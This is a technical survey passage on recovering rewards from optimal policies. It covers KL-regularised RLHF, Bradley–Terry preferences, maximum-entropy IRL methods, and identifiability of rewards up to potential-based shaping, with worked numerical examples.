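# Recovering Rewards from Optimal Policies and the Role of the Normalising Constant in Preference Learning

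## Background: rewards, policies and comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score called the reward. Normally a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm looks for behaviour that scores highly. The reverse problem is to observe an agent behaving well and work out what reward would make that behaviour optimal. In general, more than one reward fits. But if the agent is penalised for straying from a fixed starting behaviour, the reward is exactly a multiple of the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, plus a constant that depends only on the situation. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method for training language models on human comparisons, relies on this formula and on the fact that the constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

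### Decision problems

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each discrete time step, the world is in some state s and the agent picks an action a. The environment then returns a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, complete the definition with a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ, which sets the weight of later rewards relative to earlier ones. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 ten steps away counts as about 0.35 today. In tasks that never end, a γ below 1 also keeps the total finite.

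A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. After many episodes of trial and error, the learned policy turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

The forward problem is to find the best policy for a given reward, which is the one with the highest expected discounted total. The inverse problem, called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), is to start from a policy, or a record of what it did, and find a reward under which that policy is best. An observer of the thermostat would probably guess a reward for being close to 70°F, but a reward ten times as large would produce the same switching.

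The inverse problem matters because rewards are often hard to write down. Sun and van der Schaar give two examples. ALVINN, an early autonomous driving system, copied human drivers because nobody had a formula for good driving, and acrobatic robot motions are easier to demonstrate than to describe. They write MDP\R for a decision process whose reward is missing. One approach is imitation learning, which in its simplest version raises the probability of the actions the expert took. IRL first recovers a reward, which can then score actions the expert never tried.

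### A whole response as one action

Text generation fits the same scheme. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. For example, taking the action "is" in the state "The color of the sky" always leads to "The color of the sky is". Sun and van der Schaar point out that with a discount factor of γ = 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is as good as a correct answer of 300. A smaller γ favours shorter answers. The reward is missing, however, because the environment provides no signal that a reply was helpful.

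Most work on learning from human preferences simplifies this picture by treating the prompt x as the only state and the complete response y as a single action. Lambert notes that there are then no transitions, because the response does not determine the next prompt, and no discounting, because one score r(x, y) covers the whole response. In reinforcement learning, this kind of one-step problem is called a bandit problem. The policy becomes π(y|x), the probability of giving response y to prompt x. For a language model, this is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the successive tokens of y. The forward problem is then to choose π to maximise the average of r(x, y).

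### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

The best policy under that objective puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or spreads it over several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and argue that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In practice, the collapse makes output less fluent and less varied, which earlier researchers had seen in tasks from translation to code generation.

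The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, typically the same language model as it stood before this stage of training. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under π and its probability under π_ref. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the two policies changes the value. With the trained policy in first place, as here, the divergence is infinite whenever π gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under π_ref. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement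 Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count this as a protection, since it keeps the optimiser away from degenerate text that has almost no probability under the reference model.

The regularised objective is then to choose π so as to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts from a dataset and responses from π, and β is the regularisation strength. Because the KL term is itself an average over responses from π, the penalty can go inside the reward: each response earns r(x,y) − β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and the policy maximises the mean of that.

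To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/2. The last three columns give the value of the objective, using natural logarithms.

| Policy | Mean reward | KL | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A half of the time (the reference) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
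| A three times in four | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.62 | −0.56 |
| Always A | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.31 | −5.93 |

Of the three policies, the one that always picks A scores best when the penalty is weak, the compromise when it is intermediate, and the reference when it is strong. As β falls to zero, the penalty vanishes and the problem reverts to maximising reward alone, which brings back the collapse. As β grows without limit, no reward justifies departing from the reference, so the reference is the best policy. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe β as setting how much reward is needed to justify moving a given distance from the starting model.

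The penalty has practical motives besides variety. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wanted it to stop the policy from producing text on which their learned reward was no longer meaningful. They also asked people to judge only the style of a passage and relied on the KL term to keep the passage coherent and on topic. The reward and the reference policy therefore together specify what such a system is meant to do.

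### From comparisons to rewards

If nobody can write the reward down, people can still judge examples. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that labellers struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and tests on synthetic tasks indicated that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. The data is therefore a set of choices, each recording that a labeller preferred one response to a prompt x over another.

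The Bradley–Terry model connects such choices to rewards. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it in 1952, although Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s, and chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale. It gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Take rewards of 3 and 2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the better response wins 73 times in 100. Rewards of 103 and 102 give the same 73, because only the difference enters. A difference of 2 raises the figure to 88, and equal rewards make the choice a coin toss.

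The Plackett–Luce model generalises Bradley–Terry to rankings of more than two responses. Each response is ranked first with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Second place is then chosen from the remaining responses by the same rule, and so on. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the best response comes first with probability 0.67 and the middle one then beats the worst with probability 0.73, so the correct order appears about 49% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues used only the first step, asking labellers to pick the best of four responses. Wang and colleagues describe another common practice, in which people rank four to nine responses and each ranking is then split into pairs, giving 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt.

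Both models assume that choices depend on a single number for each response, which limits the preferences they can represent. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no rewards can reproduce this, because A would have to score above itself. *Lecture 8*, a set of course slides on preference data, lists this intransitivity, drift during labelling, and dependence on how the question is framed among the ways human preferences break the axioms that would justify one scalar reward. Disagreement between people is a separate difficulty. The researchers on the Ziegler team agreed with one another on only about 60% of four-way choices, where random guessing would give 25%. Bradley–Terry can fit a 60–40 split over a pair of responses, but it assigns the same reward difference whether each labeller wavers or two groups of labellers firmly disagree.

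### Training in two stages

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that has usually had some supervised training on good responses. This model also serves as π_ref. Two stages follow.

In the first, the developers sample responses from the model, collect human comparisons, and fit a reward model r_φ to them. The reward model is commonly a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of a next token. Fitting means choosing its parameters φ so that the observed choices become as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the loss for a pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l is

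−log σ(r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l)).

The loss is 0.13 for a pair that the reward model orders correctly by a margin of 2, 0.69 for a tie, and 2.13 for a pair ordered incorrectly by the same margin, so fitting the model mainly involves correcting the pairs it misorders.

The second stage trains the policy while keeping the reward model fixed. The policy generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty from the scores. A reinforcement learning algorithm then raises the probability of responses with high resulting scores. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can gain from changing the policy.

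Ziegler and colleagues ran this procedure on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. For continuing a passage in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. Summarisation went less well, and after 60,000 comparisons the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers liked the results, but the researchers suspected that some of them were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The second stage trains the policy only on the fitted reward, so the policy learns any shortcuts in that reward along with what people want.

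Another weakness is that the reward model is trained on responses from the original policy but, as policy training proceeds, has to score responses from a rather different one. Ziegler's team countered this by collecting fresh labels during training. On one of the two summarisation datasets, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained on the initial labels alone. On the style tasks, the fresh labels made little difference.

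InstructGPT, which OpenAI built to follow instructions shortly before ChatGPT, made the recipe standard. By Lambert's account, it used about 10,000 examples for the supervised step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Leading models in 2026 go through many more rounds of training, and much of their reinforcement learning uses answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. These longer recipes still include the preference stage. According to Wang and colleagues, running it with PPO requires holding four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward. Much of DPO's appeal is that it reduces this memory use by merging reward modelling and reinforcement learning into one stage.

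The second stage uses sampling because there are too many possible outputs to list. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so even the 24-token continuations in the Ziegler experiments allow about 10^113 different texts. Summing over all of them would require a probability and a reward for each. The partition function Z(x), the normalising constant of the optimal policy, is one such sum, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that even estimating it takes a lot of computation.

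## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000) gave the earliest general formulation of inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the observed agent always takes an optimal action and asked which rewards are consistent with that behaviour. Their formulation has no partition function. The question arose earlier in control theory, where Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

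### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Take a decision process with finitely many states, known transition probabilities and a reward r(s) that depends only on the state. Write a* for the action the agent takes in each state, and P_a* for the matrix whose rows give the probabilities of the next state under that action. The value v(s) is the expected discounted reward from s onwards. It satisfies v = r + γP_a*v, and solving for v gives v = (I − γP_a*)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action leads to better states on average, which means P_a*v ≥ P_a v for every alternative a. Substituting for v gives

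(P_a* − P_a)(I − γP_a*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every a ≠ a*.

This is one linear inequality for each state and each alternative action. A constant reward c satisfies all of them, because every state then has the value c/(1 − γ) and the two sides of each inequality are equal. In particular, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

Even if constant rewards are excluded, the inequalities constrain the reward only weakly. Suppose there are two states, L and R, and the agent can choose either as its next state. If it always chooses R, the inequalities reduce to r(R) ≥ r(L).

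Ng and Russell's way out was to prefer the reward that best separates the observed policy from its rivals. As Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) restate it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, the method maximises

Σ_s [expected next value under a* − expected next value under the best alternative] − λ·Σ_s |r(s)|,

subject to the inequalities above and to a bound |r(s)| ≤ r_max. The penalty, with weight λ, favours rewards that are zero in most states, and the bound stops the margins from growing for ever. The whole problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly.

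In the two-state example, the margin is r(R) − r(L) in both states. For λ below 2, the solution is r(R) = r_max and r(L) = −r_max. For λ above 2, both rewards are zero. The behaviour determines only which state is better, so the size of the difference depends on the analyst's choice of the bound r_max and the penalty λ. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general and suggest setting λ just below it.

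They tried the programme on a 16 × 16 grid in which one move in ten went in a random direction. The solver took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean they were proportional), and its optimal policy chose the right action in 94% of states. That test supplied the exact optimal policy, but when an agent pursues one goal after another, its recorded actions can contradict each other, and the programme is then likely to return r = 0. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues split the record into stretches with one goal each and fit a separate reward to each stretch. Splitting the record doesn't solve the problem of ordinary mistakes, because a driver who occasionally takes the slower road violates the inequalities without having changed goals.

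### The maximum-entropy likelihood

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the inequalities with a probability for every possible trajectory τ, a complete sequence of states and actions. They assumed a reward r_θ(τ) = θ·f(τ), where f(τ) counts features of the trajectory, such as miles of motorway or left turns, and θ holds their weights. Pieter Abbeel and Ng had shown in 2004 that a learner whose average feature counts match the demonstrator's earns the same average reward, whatever the true weights are. Many distributions over trajectories match the counts, so Ziebart's team chose the one with the highest entropy, in which the probabilities of trajectories differ only as much as the matching requires.

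To find it, one maximises −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) subject to the matching constraint and to the probabilities adding to one. With a Lagrange multiplier for each feature, collected in θ, setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives log P(τ) = θ·f(τ) + constant. The multipliers are therefore the reward weights, and

P(τ) = exp(r_θ(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ_τ′ exp(r_θ(τ′)).

This holds for deterministic dynamics, and the sum covers every trajectory possible from the given starting state. Each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e. Z(θ) equals the partition function Z(x), up to a constant factor, when the starting state is the prompt, the trajectory is the response, β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform.

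The log-likelihood of one demonstration is r_θ(τ) − log Z(θ). The gradient of the reward term is f(τ). For the other term,

∇ log Z(θ) = (1/Z(θ))·Σ_τ exp(r_θ(τ))·f(τ) = Σ_τ P(τ)·f(τ),

which is the model's average feature count. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient is therefore

demonstrator's average features − model's average features.

Each step raises the weight of features that appear more often in the demonstrations than in the model's trajectories, and fitting ends when the two feature averages are equal. If the reward is a neural network instead of a weighted sum, the same derivation holds with ∇r_θ(τ) in place of f(τ).

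Suppose three routes join two towns, with 0, 1 and 2 miles of motorway, and the observed drivers average 1.5 miles. With θ = 0, the model gives the routes equal probability and averages 1 mile, so the gradient is +0.5. With θ = 1, it averages about 1.58 miles, so the gradient is slightly negative. The model's average matches the drivers' at θ ≈ 0.83.

Without log Z, the objective in this example would be 1.5θ, and the fit would push the weight towards infinity. Log Z prevents this because it also depends on θ. Raising the weight on motorway miles also raises the score of the two-mile route, which the drivers did not always take. A demonstration is evidence for one trajectory over all the others, and every trajectory contributes to Z. A comparison between two responses to the same prompt involves only two scores, and the constant cancels. The main methods of inverse reinforcement learning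 since 2008 differ largely in how they handle the sum over trajectories.

### Dynamic programming

Ziebart and colleagues could compute the sum exactly because many trajectories pass through the same states. A backward pass starts from the end and computes, for each state, the total exponentiated reward of all paths that continue from it. Dividing an action's share by the state's total gives the probability of that action. A forward pass then uses these probabilities to compute how often the model visits each state, and these visit counts give the model's average features.

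Their data came from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. Each of the road network's more than 300,000 segments was a state, and 22 features described a route. To save time, the team summed over a restricted set of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. Choosing the fastest route achieved 72.4%, and a method that maximises margins, as Ng and Russell's does, achieved 75.3%. The fitted reward can also be interpreted. Besides its penalties for turns and road types, it penalises each additional segment by the equivalent of 1.4 seconds.

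When transitions are random, the 2008 paper multiplies each trajectory's probability by the probabilities of its transitions, an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can fail with an example in which a slow route always reaches a goal worth 1, while a shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The approximation treats the successful shortcut as a separate trajectory, with a penalty of log 2 (about 0.69) for its one-half probability. If the agent discounts the future steeply enough, the model predicts that it will take the shortcut, although the slow route always has the higher expected return.

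Ziebart's 2010 version, maximum causal entropy, corrects this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what it knows when it makes them. The agent maximises reward plus an entropy bonus at each step, an assumption known as soft optimality. Apart from a constant, this bonus is the KL penalty with a uniform reference policy and β = 1. Three equations describe the solution:

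Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a))

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The Q-function is the reward for an action plus the discounted soft value V of the next state s′, where V is a smoothed maximum of the Q-values in a state. If a state has two actions with Q-values of 1 and 0, then V is 1.31 and the agent takes the better action 73% of the time. Gleave and Toyer show that the log-likelihood, apart from terms that do not involve θ, is the demonstrator's average discounted reward minus V at the starting state. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, V at the starting state is exactly log Z.

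Dynamic programming takes demonstrations, a list of all states, and the transition probabilities as input, and returns a reward and its soft-optimal policy. Each gradient step requires a sweep over the whole state space. Text generation gains nothing from sharing states between trajectories, because each distinct prefix is a separate state.

### Estimating the sum from samples

When listing the states is impossible, sampling can estimate Z. For any distribution q over trajectories that covers all of them,

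Z(θ) = E_q[exp(r_θ(τ)) / q(τ)].

This is importance sampling, and its accuracy depends on q. For the three routes with θ = 1, the true Z is 1 + e + e² ≈ 11.1. A route drawn uniformly gives an estimate of 3.0, 8.2 or 22.2. These average to 11.1, but each is far from it. If q is the model's own distribution, every draw gives exactly Z. The best distribution to sample from is therefore the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, but finding it takes a lot of computation.

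Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues published in 2016, improves q gradually. After each update to the reward, a few steps of reinforcement learning train the sampling policy on the new reward, and the weights correct for the remaining mismatch. The method needs demonstrations and an environment to act in, but not transition probabilities, and it produces a reward network and a policy. It requires reinforcement learning throughout training, and its estimates are noisy whenever q misses trajectories with high reward. Gleave and Toyer add that the method needed several extra measures in practice, including mixing an approximation of the demonstrator's behaviour into q.

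*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same estimate to language models that solve problems in several steps. From expert solutions, it learns a process reward model, which scores each token of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. It samples from the policy being trained and weights each sample by exp(r)/π. Because these weights can be very large or very small, it computes them as logarithms and normalises them within each batch. It also scores a solution by its average reward per token, to discourage the policy from exploiting the total reward. With base models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, the method did better than earlier process reward models on mathematics and coding benchmarks. Like guided cost learning, it still alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy.

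### Replacing the sum with a classifier

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2018, avoids estimating Z by turning the problem into classification. A classifier sees state–action pairs from the demonstrator and from the current policy, and estimates the probability that a pair is the demonstrator's as

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / [exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)].

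The policy's probability π(a|s) is known, so only the function f has to be learned from data. The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). Averaged over the policy's actions, this is f plus an entropy bonus, so training pushes the policy towards the soft-optimal policy for the reward f.

When the policy matches the demonstrator's, π_E, the best classifier assigns probability 1/2 to every state-action pair. This requires f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s), which equals Q(s,a) − V(s) for a soft-optimal demonstrator. The exponential of f then sums to one over the actions in each state, so f needs no separate normalising constant. However, f differs from the reward, and recovering the reward from it requires further assumptions about the environment.

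AIRL needs the same inputs as guided cost learning and returns f together with a policy. Its guarantee applies only once training has converged. Before that, as Gleave and Toyer point out, a classifier update may not follow the maximum-entropy gradient. Adversarial training is also unstable in practice, and small implementation details can decide whether it works.

A successful policy is weak evidence that the inferred reward is right. Gleave and Toyer mention Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. A fixed positive reward for every step before the fall is enough to produce movement that looks competent, so a method can appear to succeed on Hopper without having learned anything about the demonstrator.

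A reward that people can inspect would help catch such failures. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes rewards as Python programs and revises them in an evolutionary search that uses AIRL's classification loss to measure their quality. On the simulated four-legged Ant robot, policies trained on these programs scored 5,707 or 6,085, depending on the language model. AIRL scored 4,308 with 200 demonstrations, and training on the true reward gave 6,239. On the Humanoid robot, AIRL scored 6,512 and GRACE at most 5,921. Each task took about 2,000 calls to the language model, and the search still trains policies to find where a reward fails.

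### Searching over Q-functions

The expensive part of all these methods is the inner loop, which finds or improves a policy for each candidate reward. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the need for a separate search over rewards by making the Q-function the unknown. Rearranging the equation for Q gives

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ·E[V(s′)].

The inverse soft Bellman operator recovers the reward for an action by subtracting the discounted expected soft value of the next state from the action's Q-value. For a fixed policy, it gives a one-to-one correspondence between Q-functions and rewards. Suppose Q(s,a) is 2, γ is 0.9 and the action leads to a state with Q-values of 1 and 0. Under the soft-optimal policy for those Q-values, V(s′) is ln(e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 1.31, so the reward is 2 − 0.9 × 1.31 ≈ 0.82.

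The change of variables from rewards to Q makes the normalising term easy to compute. In terms of rewards, V at the starting state depends on everything that could happen afterwards, but in terms of Q it is log Σ_a exp(Q(s₀,a)), which sums only over the actions in that state. The best policy for a given Q also has a closed form, π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), so there is no need for an inner search for a policy. Garg and colleagues prove that the resulting objective is concave in Q, so any local maximum is also a global maximum, although this guarantee does not extend to the parameters of a neural network.

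In the version that uses only recorded demonstrations, the objective to maximise has two parts:

E[Q(s,a) − V(s)] − (1/4α)·E[(Q(s,a) − γV(s′))²].

The first part is the average log-probability of the demonstrator's actions, and maximising it alone would be plain imitation. The second part penalises large recovered rewards, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Only the second part involves the dynamics, because it ties the Q-value in one state to the values in the next.

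IQ-Learn takes demonstrations, with or without access to the environment, and returns a Q-function from which both the policy and the reward can be computed. With one demonstration of the Humanoid task and access to the simulator, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 645 for the best competing method. On Hopper, the recovered rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.99. Continuous actions add back some computation, because the sum over actions becomes an integral and the method has to train a separate policy network to approximate it. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to reuse elsewhere.

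Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, dispense with alternating updates even for continuous actions. They begin by fitting a diffusion policy, an imitation model that turns random noise into an action through repeated small corrections. Those corrections estimate the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the action. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) and V does not depend on the action, this is also the gradient of Q. (The general version allows for a reference policy and a temperature.) The remaining steps run once each:

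1. Fit a Q-function whose gradient matches the diffusion policy's, with the demonstrated actions scoring above nearby alternatives.
2. Fit V by regression, using the condition that the policy's probabilities must add to one.
3. Estimate an offset for each state and add it to Q and V, because gradients with respect to the action do not reveal the overall level of Q in a state.
4. Read off the reward from Q and V with the same equation that IQ-Learn uses.

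The method needs only recorded trajectories. On a maze and three simulated manipulation benchmarks, it trained two to three times as fast as the quickest alternative in most settings, with rewards of similar or better quality. It requires actions that can be varied smoothly, so it does not apply directly to choosing tokens.

### The same rule in economics

Economists reached the softmax rule π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) separately, through dynamic discrete choice models, which John Rust developed in the 1980s. In each period of these models, the agent always takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a random shock to that action's appeal that the agent sees and the analyst does not. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve often used for extreme values, averaging over them gives exactly the softmax probabilities. With two actions,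 the difference between the shocks follows the logistic curve, so the agent chooses the first with probability σ(Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with Q-values in place of rewards. The analyst cannot tell from the recorded actions whether the agent randomises or responds perfectly to hidden shocks.

V is the same for all actions in a state, so log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) equals Q(s,a) − Q(s,b). In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller used this relation to estimate preferences from observed choice frequencies without an inner loop that solves the decision problem again for each candidate reward.

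van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, build on it with modern machine learning. They take log π(a|s) itself as a provisional reward, one of the many that would produce the observed behaviour. To single out one reward, the analyst adds a normalisation, such as a reward of zero for a reference action in every state, and then solves one further Bellman equation. Their estimators come with confidence intervals, which flexible inverse reinforcement learning methods generally lack. The intervals cover sampling error but take the normalisation as given, and no amount of data on the agent's choices in that environment can test it.

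## What an optimal policy reveals about the reward and what it leaves open

Analysts need such a normalisation because even a perfectly known policy is optimal for many different rewards. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which ones, assuming that the observer knows the policy, transition probabilities, discount factor γ and weight λ on the agent's entropy bonus. This λ corresponds to the regularisation strength β, and the maximum-causal-entropy equations are the case λ = 1.

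### A reward for every value function

Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward makes π optimal and gives each state the soft value v(s):

r(s,a) = λ·log π(a|s) − γ·E[v(s′)] + v(s),

where the expectation is over the next state s′ after action a in state s.

A policy π is optimal only for rewards of the form r(s,a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)], where λ is the entropy weight. This follows from the softmax rule, λ·log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), by substituting r(s,a) + γ·E[v(s′)] for Q(s,a) and v(s) for V(s).

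The other half of the proof shows that this reward really does produce the soft value v. Let V be the soft value that it produces, and let g = (V − v)/λ. Substituting the formula for r into the equation for V gives

exp(g(s)) = Σ_a π(a|s)·exp(γ·E[g(s′)]).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of terms that are at most exp(γ·max g), so in the state where g is largest, max g ≤ γ·max g. Because γ is below 1, max g cannot be positive. The same argument in the state where g is smallest shows that min g cannot be negative. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the agent's optimal policy is π.

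Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state add to one, so the policy determines only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The remaining n are the values v(s). With 10 states and 5 actions, for example, the policy determines 40 of the 50 numbers and leaves 10 free.

### Two rewards behind one policy

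An action can be attractive because of its immediate reward or the value of where it leads, and the policy depends only on the sum of the two. Suppose λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. In state 1, the agent moves to state 2 with probability 0.8 and stays with probability 0.2. In state 2, the only action is to stay.

With v = 0 in both states, the reward is log π. The reward is log 0.8 = −0.22 for going, log 0.2 = −1.61 for staying, and 0 in state 2. If v(1) stays at 0 but v(2) is 2, the reward for going becomes −0.22 − 0.9 × 2 = −2.02, while the reward for staying is still −1.61. The reward in state 2 becomes 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2 per step, which gives a discounted total of 2 over an infinite future.

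Both rewards produce the same 80–20 policy. Under the log-policy reward, going has a higher immediate reward than staying. Under the other, which I will call the deferred reward, going has a lower immediate reward, but the agent accepts this to reach state 2. An observer therefore cannot tell from the policy which action has the higher immediate reward, or by how much. If γ were zero, the term for the next state would vanish and log[π(go)/π(stay)] would equal the immediate reward for going minus that for staying.

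### Potential-based shaping

Two rewards that share a policy, with value functions v₁ and v₂, differ by w(s) − γ·E[w(s′)], where w = v₂ − v₁. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied changes of this form in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* because designers often add small intermediate rewards to help an agent learn faster, and these can backfire. In slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for every move and gains 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, the bicycle gains 2 by moving forward and loses 1 by moving back. It therefore gains 1 on every round trip, so without discounting it does better by never arriving. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm saw this happen in 1998, when their simulated rider circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

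Potential-based shaping avoids the problem. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the bicycle example, a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal adds 3 for a move forward and takes away 3 for a move back, so round trips lose money again. In general, the additions along a trajectory come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

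When the shaping terms are summed along a trajectory, they all cancel except the potential of the starting state. Every policy's value therefore changes by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The freedom that the Cao theorem leaves in the reward is shaping with Φ = −w.

According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Evan Porteus had published a similar result in 1975. Ng and colleagues added a partial converse, that any change to the reward other than shaping or multiplying by a positive number can lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment. This converse does not limit which rewards can explain an agent's behaviour in one known environment. If the agent always takes the best action, a reward of 1 for the observed action and 0 for every other would explain its behaviour, whatever the true reward. A soft-optimal agent's action probabilities also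 show how much better one action is than another, so an observer can determine the reward up to shaping.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, traces this result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it for discrete choice models in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to more general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. In these spaces, the reward can also change freely on any set of situations that the optimal policy reaches with probability zero.

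### Comparing policies without knowing the reward

Since shaping moves every policy's value equally, some questions have the same answer under all the candidate rewards. Let r be the true reward, V its soft value, and λ = 1. The log-policy reward differs from r by −V(s) + γ·E[V(s′)]. Van der Laan and colleagues use this to prove that, for any policy π′,

value of π′ under log π = value of π′ under r − E[V(s₀)],

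where value means the expected discounted reward without the entropy bonus, and s₀ is the starting state. The subtracted term does not depend on π′. An analyst can therefore score two policies with log π and obtain the true difference between them.

In the two-state example, starting from state 1, always going is worth −0.22 under the log-policy reward and always staying is worth −1.61/(1 − 0.9) = −16.09. Under the deferred reward, always going gives a reward of −2.02 immediately and then 0.9 × 2 = 1.80, for the same total of −0.22, and always staying is still worth −16.09. The values agree because v(1) is zero in both cases. If v(1) were 5, both policies would be worth 5 more, and the difference between them would still be 15.87.

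The log-policy reward also predicts what the same agent would do if it had fewer options, for instance after a hospital restricts the treatments it offers, or if it chose more or less randomly. Shaping does not change these new policies either, so van der Laan's team can estimate how much the agent would gain or lose compared with its present behaviour.

All of this requires the discount factor and the transition probabilities that shaped the original behaviour. If the analyst evaluates policies with a discount factor γ′ instead of γ, the terms in w no longer cancel. They leave

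w(s₀) + (γ′ − γ)·E[w(s₁) + γ′w(s₂) + γ′²w(s₃) + …],

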